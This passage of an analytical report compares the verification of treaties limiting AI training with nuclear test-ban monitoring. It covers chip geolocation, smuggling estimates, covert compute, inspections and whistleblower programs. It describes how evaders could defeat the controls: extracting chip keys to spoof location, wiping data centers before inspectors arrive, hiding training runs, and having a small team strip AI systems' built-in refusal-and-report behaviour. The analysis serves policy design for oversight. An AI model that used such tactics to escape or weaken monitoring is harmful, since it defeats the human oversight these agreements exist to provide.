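Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. An answer that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. Real signals travel more slowly and take indirect routes, so the chip is probably much closer. An evader can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so it can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. With servers in several places, the monitor can narrow down the chip's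 location without learning the exact address.

The location check depends on the chip's secret key. An evader who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and take the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against this, and that the location check would come with newly made chips or with an extra processor attached to existing ones. CNAS thinks software could be enough and suggests making regular location checks a condition of export licenses. The proposals differ mainly because CNAS is concerned with smugglers, while Scher and Thiergart are concerned with governments that could pay specialists to take a chip apart.

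A chip in a hidden data center would stop responding. The monitor would then know which chip was missing and who had last exported or owned it, but not where it was.

### Smuggling into China as a test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. This is the best available evidence of how well a government can track chips that others have strong reasons to hide. However, it is evidence about weak accounting, because the United States had no register of resales and no routine location checks, and selling the chips is legal once they are inside China.

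Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Subtracting that count from the imports leaves 50,000 chips missing, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and that its owners may have ties to China. This does not prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

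Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on how chips leave lawful trade and the other on how they reach buyers in China.

For the first, its researchers added up publicly alleged cases and then corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling:

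S = A × r / d

where S is the total smuggled, A the amount in the alleged cases, r the share of that amount that really reached China, and d the share of all smuggling that comes to light. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of this comes from Megaspeed and from one indictment, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment states explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. No court has yet ruled on most of the allegations.

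The value of d has an even larger effect. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases really reached China, the total smuggled would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25%, and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar spread, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

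The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, if 75 sellers sold 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000. Epoch AI also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

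The combined range is narrower than either of the two original ranges because Epoch AI averaged the two results. This would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but both results drew on the same press investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch AI also says the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, but its own simulation gives about a one in 20 chance that it is below 290,000.

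ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, and CNAS have reached similar estimates, ChinaTalk for the total through 2025 and CNAS for 2024 alone. The figures in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
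| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025.

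CNAS looked for evidence itself. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers considered the data unreliable. Even so, the growth is striking. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) had expected smugglers to bring in only hundreds of chips that year, or at most a few thousand.

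Official documents show much less. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) identified purchases of at least 56 restricted chips by universities and research institutes in Chinese procurement contracts from a period of six and a half months. The chips were often part of large orders for many other products. C4ADS regards its totals as almost certainly too low, and an auditor who relied on such documents alone would miss nearly all the restricted chips.

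The smugglers' methods of concealment were simple. According to CNAS, they used foreign shell companies and labeled shipments as tea or toys. The profits from three reported cases were probably more than twice the bureau's yearly budget for enforcing export controls. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still lists the order as a diversion. A better-funded monitor with a register could probably have prevented much of this, but it would also face a government's intelligence service, whereas the US bureau mostly faced traders.

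### What the missing chips could train

The table shows how long each stock of chips would take to complete training runs of two sizes. It assumes 40% utilization and, more importantly, that all the chips are in one well-connected cluster.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $120 million order | 2,400 | 12 days | 3.3 years |
| Chips missing from Megaspeed's sites | 111,000 | 6.3 hours | 26 days |
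| All smuggling, low estimate | 290,000 | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| All smuggling, median | 660,000 | 64 minutes | 4.4 days |
| All smuggling, high estimate | 1.6 million | 26 minutes | 1.8 days |

Nobody could achieve the times in the last three rows, because the chips are not in one place. Smugglers sold them in lots of a few dozen to a few thousand to many competing buyers, who use them for their own business. To train one model, a government would have to seize the chips and move them, or link them over ordinary connections and accept the losses of low-communication training. At 16 chips per site, 660,000 H100s would fill more than 41,000 sites. In Rahman's simulation, 4,706 such sites only matched a centralized run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

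The chips also differ in type. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that an H100-equivalent reflects only a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The measure leaves out memory, memory bandwidth, and software, all of which affect how well chips work together.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. CSIS considers these totals the wrong measure because what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing power in at least one laboratory to match American models.

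That is reassuring about frontier models but much less so about low thresholds. A single buyer could install the 2,400 H100s from the $120 million order in one building. In 12 days, they would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, so a monitor enforcing that limit would have to find every diverted order of this size.

### Chips held abroad or rented

Even a perfect register of chip locations would not show who is using the chips. US export rules restrict moving chips to China, but they generally allow a Chinese company to rent chips in another country, subject to sanctions and end-use rules. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate for this reason. Renting would also make violations of a training agreement hard to attribute. If a banned run took place in Malaysia, on machines that a Singaporean company operated for a customer with a Chinese parent company,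 at least three governments could deny responsibility.

Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented computing power as the cloud company's, even when an AI laboratory is using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate attempt to estimate how much computing power developers use, but the estimate covers only five of the largest developers, all American or American-owned.

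International law offers a monitor some help, because a state may claim authority over its own citizens and companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. The US government could therefore order an American company to keep records of its customers at a data center in another country. To see how far this authority would reach, Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026).

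| Nationality of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country's own (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. A rule for American cloud companies could therefore cover about half of the investment, if the companies complied and the host countries didn't object. The last row is more worrying for a monitor, because it shows that the researchers could not identify the operator from public sources for more than half of the projects. Host governments presumably know who the operators are, so an agreement could require them to disclose this.

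The shares are rough because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in late 2024 and used investment as a stand-in for computing power. China and some other countries also reveal little about their projects, so the Chinese share is probably too low.

Attribution should still be easier here than after a nuclear explosion at sea. The data center stays where it is, and its operator has contracts, invoices and user accounts. A customer can hide behind shell companies, as Megaspeed's ownership shows, but someone has to pay the bill every month. Attribution depends mainly on the operator's cooperation, and the United States and China might not accept the word of each other's cloud companies.

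### How much could a hidden project achieve?

Scientists who studied the test ban asked what a state would gain from the small explosions it could hide. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has asked the same about hidden chips. Its Plan A, released in July 2026, proposes slowing AI research so that superintelligence does not arrive before 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones, and move them into data centers each side could audit.

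In a supplement to the plan, the AI Futures Project estimates how much AI computing power China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Assuming that China prepares competently for a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces its side competently, it estimates with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, uses 1.5% in his introduction, slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

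This target looks demanding given the smuggling figures. If 3% of the 200 million went missing, the share smugglers may have diverted by 2025, China would have 6 million hidden H100-equivalents, four times the median. But much of what smugglers have brought in so far is probably in ordinary commercial use, and China might declare it under an agreement. All 660,000 of those H100-equivalents would also be only about 0.3% of the stock in 2029. The estimate is therefore plausible if enforcement improves well before the agreement, but optimistic if enforcement stays as it was through 2025.

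In absolute terms, even the median is a lot of computing power. At 40% utilization, 1.5 million H100-equivalents in one cluster could perform about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, nearly 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Alexander nevertheless reports that the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The forecast depends on three assumptions:

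- Researchers need a great deal of computing power to test new ideas, and the hidden project would have about 30 times less than the leading laboratories had before the agreement.
- The hidden project could not copy many new algorithms. Under the plan, lawful developers would improve their models mainly by using more chips, which are harder to copy than ideas.
- Monitors of lawful data centers would notice if the hidden project tried to use the best permitted models for its research.

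The AI Futures Project estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It thinks the agreement is much more likely to collapse. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman cites the project's estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement fails or suffers serious damage within ten years, and notes that individual authors give the whole plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. He objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the plan, but it does not affect the estimate of what hidden chips could do.

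Other critics dispute the estimate itself. One objection is based on the human brain, which by some calculations performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have over a million times that computing power, so a sufficiently brain-like design might let it catch up quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that people have looked for such a design for a long time without success, and that sudden leaps of this kind at low levels of computing power are rare. These are reasons to think a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but they offer less reassurance over 14 years, especially if capable AI systems help with the search.

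The second assumption also conflicts with Plan A's requirement that developers publish their research so that nobody can hide a dangerous advance. The covert project can use any new algorithm they publish. Relying on chips for progress reduces this problem, but the researcher Tom Davidson has pointed out that if the agreement collapsed, both countries would have enormous numbers of chips ready for an unrestricted race.

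A stricter agreement would avoid such a build-up but would make each hidden chip more valuable. In Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would compete with lawful AI systems that run on hundreds of millions of chips and could help defend against it. If governments had shut down AI development and dismantled the chip industry, the same 100,000 chips might give their owner a decisive advantage. How much hidden compute a monitor can tolerate therefore depends on how much the agreement allows everyone else. The AI Futures Project describes its modeling of covert projects as very uncertain and says its team members had different intuitions about it.

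### The same model from a smaller run

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If F₀ is the compute that a certain model takes today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years the same model takes

F = F₀ / g^t

The next table starts from a run of 10^26 FLOP and uses the estimate of a factor of three per year that Scher and colleagues cite. The last column shows the draft treaty's 16-chip allowance.

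| Years from now | Compute for an equally capable model | Time on 2,400 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 years | 500 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 135 days | 56 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 days | 6 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 40 hours | 8 months |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.4 hours | 4 weeks |

If this pace continued, a stock of chips that was harmless when the register opened could become dangerous within a few years, even if no more chips were smuggled. An agreement that restricts research should slow the fall in the compute needed. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes under a restrictive treaty, it would take 11 years to fall by a factor of 100, compared with about four in the table. The table may also exaggerate what small owners could do. Some commentators on Plan A argue that most past gains came from methods that work well only at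 large scale, and such gains would help an owner of 16 chips much less than an owner of 100,000.

An evader would benefit from better methods only after learning them through publication, theft or its own research. Commercial secrecy therefore gives a monitor some extra time, and the open research in Plan A would remove it.

A monitor can lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but each reduction brings more owners under the rules. At 16 H100-equivalents, the register covers companies and well-equipped laboratories. Lowering the threshold to one or two would add many university departments and some private workstations. Alexander expects that once researchers can train a dangerous model on ordinary academic hardware, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other will work, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines. He thinks governments have at most a few decades before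 that point.

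## Inspections, insiders and ambiguous evidence

Missing chips, an unexplained source of heat or a classifier's alarm can make a monitor suspicious, but other governments will want better evidence before they punish anyone. Test-ban negotiators hoped to get that evidence from on-site inspections, but could not agree on how many to allow.

### Three inspections a year, or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unexplained signals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and settled that year for a partial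 ban that needed no inspections.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year brought 100 unexplained signals, one of them from a test. Inspecting the sites of three signals chosen at random would find the test 3% of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 7% of the time. A small quota is useful mainly if analysts can first narrow the list of signals.

The 1996 treaty has no yearly quota on inspections, and any party can request one based on IMS data, its own technical monitoring or both. The treaty's Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide. According to Baker, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve, so 22 members can block a request by voting no or abstaining. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and may search a continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction. They could look around, set up sensors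 and drill for samples, in search of radioactive material, cavities, crushed rock and aftershocks.

None of this is possible until the treaty enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

### Two small events near Lop Nur

On February 6, 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to hide it. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. Earlier US reports had only expressed concern. One from June 2020, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, mentioned containment chambers for explosives and extensive digging at Lop Nur, China's test site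 in Xinjiang.

China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Russia backed China, and a Kremlin spokesman said that neither country had conducted any nuclear tests. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by February 17, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish research institute PISM.

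*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, quotes CTBTO head Robert Floyd as saying on February 6 that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test. In a CTBTO statement on February 17, Floyd said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". Both were far below the level of about 500 tons at which the IMS can identify a test, so the data could not establish their cause. The statements are compatible, because a network can detect an event without being able to identify it, but the first could easily suggest that the sensors had picked up nothing.

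On the same day, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw presented the American evidence. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, and OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Liang reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a signal, with compressional waves that were strong compared with its shear waves. That pattern can point to an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

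The magnitude is also inconclusive. Under the National Research Council's formulas, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a coupled explosion of about 20 tons in a stable region or 50 tons in a tectonically active one. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, the council's range for hard rock, the true yield would be between 400 tons and 2 kilotons. The lower end fits the American claim about hundreds of tons. But the council's rule of thumb implies that more than 350 seismic events a day worldwide reach magnitude 2.75, nearly all of them unrelated to nuclear testing.

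Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* explains that two shocks in quick succession can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometers apart, much too far for a cavity collapse. However, locations for such weak events are uncertain, and NORSAR could not place its signal precisely. The same uncertainty would have hampered an inspection. An inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction, so one area could not have included both points.

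CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images. CSIS also searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at the test site on the day of the alleged test. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometers away, which CSIS considered unlikely to be related.

Inspectors at the right spot could still find evidence. Almost no argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms in rock around a nuclear explosion, would be left, because its half-life is 35 days. But cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, would remain, along with the cavity or rubble.

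The two governments have since held confidential talks in which US officials raised their doubts, as Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) reported in September. On September 30, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests. The explosion imitated a decoupled nuclear test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). It may provide some of the missing data on such tests.

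In October, news outlets reported that the US and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) says that China raised the idea first and that the talks covered national laboratories. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that Washington was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, but that China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal.

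Such visits could begin before the treaty takes effect. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) proposes that the nuclear powers voluntarily install neutron detectors at their test sites. These could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The detectors would help with future experiments but could not resolve the dispute about 2020.

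### How well inspections have worked

In each of the three groups of nuclear treaties that Baker reviewed, the strongest monitoring system in wide use had no known major failure, but evaders have rarely made a serious attempt to defeat these systems. The IMS detected all six North Korean tests, but North Korea announced them rather than hiding them. Even if they had been a random sample of hidden tests, detecting all six would be statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 61%.

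Three treaties on American and Soviet or Russian missiles and warheads, the last of them New START, combined inspections with satellite monitoring. They set annual quotas of between 10 and 28 inspections. Inspectors went only to declared sites, and governments relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones. Across all three treaties, Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation, a US claim that Russia had developed and flight-tested a banned missile. He tentatively judged that American monitoring was adequate in that case.

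The clearest failures came from the early safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards worked well at declared sites, and no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from such a site. But they failed to detect secret facilities built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq's program operated partly in buildings next to declared ones, and the IAEA learned how far the program had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

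Negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them. After 1991, states agreed to Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places, typically with 24 hours' notice. These powers have a short track record and do not produce quick answers. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with such agreements in force.

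An AI agreement that relied on taps and recomputation at declared data centers would not cover undeclared ones, the same gap that early IAEA safeguards had. The IAEA still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to find suspect sites. Its inspections are useful even when an intelligence agency already knows about a site, because other states may not believe an accusation based on a rival government's secret sources.

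### What inspectors could find in a data center

Physical evidence of nuclear work is hard to remove. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran. Several years after Israel bombed a building in Syria, the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor. AI training leaves much less physical evidence. The verification literature does not appear to describe any mark that would remain on a chip after its memory was cleared and show that the chip had trained a particular model.

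Inspectors who arrived during a run would have much more to look at. They could count the chips, trace the cables, examine what was in memory and compare the site with its declaration. Within hours, however, the operator could switch the chips to running a permitted model. Amodo Design estimates that completely wiping a machine, including its disks, takes about a day. An operator could wipe many machines at once, so the IAEA's usual notice period would be about long enough to clear a whole site, and the six days in the test-ban treaty would be far more than enough.

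The finished model is easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes and would just fit on a drive that Baker and colleagues priced at $90. If inspectors found the file, they could work out the number of parameters (N) from its size, but not the number of training tokens (D), and they would need both to estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND. They could make a rough guess at D by testing the model's abilities, but that would not show where the training took place.

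| Evidence | How long it may last | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model and gradients in chip memory | Minutes after a warning | That the chips were training |
| Saved copies and logs on disks | About a day after a warning | Size and history of the run |
| Chips, cables and cooling equipment | Until the operator removes them | What the site could have done |
| Records at utilities, banks and suppliers | Often years | Approximate capacity and energy use |
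| Hashes that the monitor already holds | As long as the monitor keeps them | Whether the operator later changed its records |
| Memories of staff | Years | What the run was for |

The most durable evidence therefore lies outside the site or is recorded before anyone becomes suspicious. Hashes are the closest counterpart to radioactive debris, because the operator cannot erase them. But a monitor has hashes only from sites with taps, and an undeclared site would have no taps. Short-notice inspections matter more for such sites, as do simultaneous visits when a run may involve many nodes. If the monitor was already metering a suspect site's power, it could also check whether the load changed suddenly after it announced a visit. A sudden change would not prove a violation, but the operator would have to explain it.

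Daley argues that finding a banned run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning. He therefore wants evidence to be gathered during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement. The same chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and records of their use could reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power in a crisis. Daley expects a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads states to restrict access, the restrictions leave more uncertainty, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. He proposes designing each check to reveal little beyond whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected side see what data the monitor has kept. He acknowledges that nobody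 has shown this to work for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

### People who know

When little physical evidence survives, the people involved become more important. Large AI models have needed large teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, using the lists in technical reports. The developers defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many builders, maintenance workers and suppliers who could notice a violation.

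More kinds of people could find out about a secret data center than about secret work at a declared one. Construction crews, chip suppliers, guards, purchasing staff and accountants might all realize that a secret data center exists. At a declared site, the building and the chips need no explanation, so an evader could limit the secret to the researchers, some managers and the staff who run the cluster.

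Baker and colleagues suggest a whistleblower program that both sides accept in advance. The developer would regularly send relevant employees to an office the monitor controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell from the schedule who had reported something. Employees would check the declarations about their own work, and might notice a false one even if they did not know about the violation. To discourage made-up accusations, the monitor could pay rewards only for reports it had independently confirmed.

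The best evidence that whistleblower programs work comes from domestic law. Baker and colleagues cite about $600 million in awards by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023. Since awards are 10 to 30% of the fines that tips help to bring about, the fines came to at least $2 billion. These figures cover only successful cases, so they don't show what share of fraud whistleblowers reveal. American law also protects employees who report an employer to an American regulator, whereas a citizen who reports a secret state project to a foreign inspector may face prison for treason.

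Even work on related evidence can be dangerous. Supporters and a US senator said that Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, had been detained in China on spying charges since November 2024 (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*). Their report does not connect the case to the Lop Nur dispute.

Interviews are easier to arrange because they do not depend on anyone volunteering information. Inspectors can ask employees the same narrow questions separately and look for contradictions. Well-prepared employees may still lie undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

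Financial investigators can look for money that does not match an organization's declared work. Baker and colleagues treat audits only as a supplement because an evader can forge documents, although forgery is riskier if the accountants can report it. Epoch AI assumed a 25% detection rate for chip smuggling, which gives a rough idea of what to expect, though a government that controls its own banks could probably hide more.

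### How likely is at least one leak?

If n people know about a violation and each has an independent probability q of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is

L = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The next table applies this to GPT-4's 85 core contributors, its full contributor list, and Gemini's contributor list. The values of q are illustrative because no reliable figure exists for secret AI projects.

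| People who know | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.8% | 8% | 57% |
| 287 | 3% | 25% | 94% |
| 1,254 | 12% | 71% | More than 99.9% |

The result depends heavily on q and just as heavily on the assumption of independence. Members of a secret project live under the same laws, go through the same vetting and hear the same justification for the work. If one of them is too loyal or too frightened to talk, the others probably are as well.

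Suppose there is a 90% chance that the evader's security is perfect and nobody talks, and a 10% chance that it is poor and each person has a 1% chance of talking. Each person's average chance of talking is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,254 people falls from 71% to 10%, and adding more people cannot raise it further. For any given average, shared conditions like these always make a leak less likely than the simple formula suggests.

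The formula also overstates n if most staff do not know the work is banned. An engineer may tune a training program without knowing how large the run is or whether anyone has declared it. Iraq kept its nuclear weapons program from inspectors until it lost a war, so monitors should be cautious about assuming that large projects cannot stay secret.

Automation may further reduce the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues expect that some humans would remain as managers, builders and maintenance workers even if AI systems did all the engineering. They suggest requiring such systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The evader would then need people to remove this behavior, and those people could disclose the violation. But a small, trusted team might be enough to remove it.

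After a leak, the monitor still has to investigate whether the source is honest, mistaken or part of a deception. It may also be unable to publish the evidence without exposing the source.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Monitors will often have to decide what to do while they are still unsure. Baker and colleagues describe five responses, in increasing order of severity:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could deal with anomalies routinely, as in earlier arms control agreements.
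2. **Investigate more closely.** The monitor interviews more people, checks a larger sample of chips or work, or assigns more analysts to the suspicious site.
3. **Ask for more access.** Automated checks might reveal more than a yes or no, and with the developer's consent inspectors might eventually read its code.
4. **Demand a pause.** In an emergency, the developer shuts down some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
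5. **Impose part of a penalty.** The other parties respond to a probable violation with a reduced penalty, or with a full one only some of the time, so that an evader cannot profit from a series of ambiguous violations.

A refusal to cooperate can count as evidence too. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without first resolving its suspicions, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could make obstruction a violation in itself. Otherwise, an evader would do better to block an inspection than to let inspectors find evidence.

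How sure the monitor needs to be depends on the response. If p is the probability that the violation is real, M the loss from ignoring a real violation and F the cost of acting against an innocent party, acting is better on average when

p > F / (F + M)

Asking a question does almost no harm, so even a small suspicion justifies it. If a mistaken pause would do a tenth as much harm as a missed violation, the monitor should demand a pause when the probability of a violation, p, exceeds about 9%. If a mistaken penalty would do as much harm as a missed violation, the monitor should impose a penalty only when p exceeds 50%. The formula assumes that the response would prevent the whole loss, which is too optimistic if the developer has already copied the model.

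In a dispute, the two sides will disagree about all three quantities. They could leave themselves less to argue about by deciding in advance which anomalies justify which response. For AI, they would also have to agree on how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. Daley warns that opponents can otherwise present every imaginable form of evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

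At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, pausing 100,000 chips would directly cost about $4.8 million a day, or $67 million for two weeks. Pausing 2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI's figures imply for China at the end of 2025, would cost nearly $100 million a day. These figures exclude the harm to hospitals, banks and other customers who depend on the chips. A rival could also raise false alarms to slow a competitor, so the agreement would need a penalty for abuse. If a state makes a frivolous inspection request, the test-ban treaty allows the treaty's council to charge that state for the resulting preparations and suspend its right to make further requests.

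False accusations can have far worse consequences. In 2003, twelve years after inspectors learned that they had missed a real nuclear program in Iraq, the United States and its allies invaded the country on the charge that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Search teams later found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

A trusted monitor can also help clear a country that has been wrongly accused. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Floyd publicly rejected social media claims that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 had been nuclear tests. He could not do the same for China because the Lop Nur events were too small. Immediately before accusing China, DiNanno had mentioned President Trump's plan to resume testing, and Rusten expects that if one major nuclear power resumed testing, others would follow. If the 2020 signals came from earthquakes, a mistaken accusation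 could help end a testing moratorium that all five major nuclear powers have declared since 1996.
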